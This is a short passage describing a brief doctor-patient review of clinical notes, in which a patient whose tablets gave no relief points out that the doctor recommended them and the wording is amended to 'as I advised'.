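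The review might take 20 seconds with the patient whose tablets failed. The doctor reads out, "Pain still ten out of ten. Took the tablets as directed, no relief," and asks what is missing. The patient might reply that the doctor recommended those tablets, and the doctor could change "as directed" to "as I advised".
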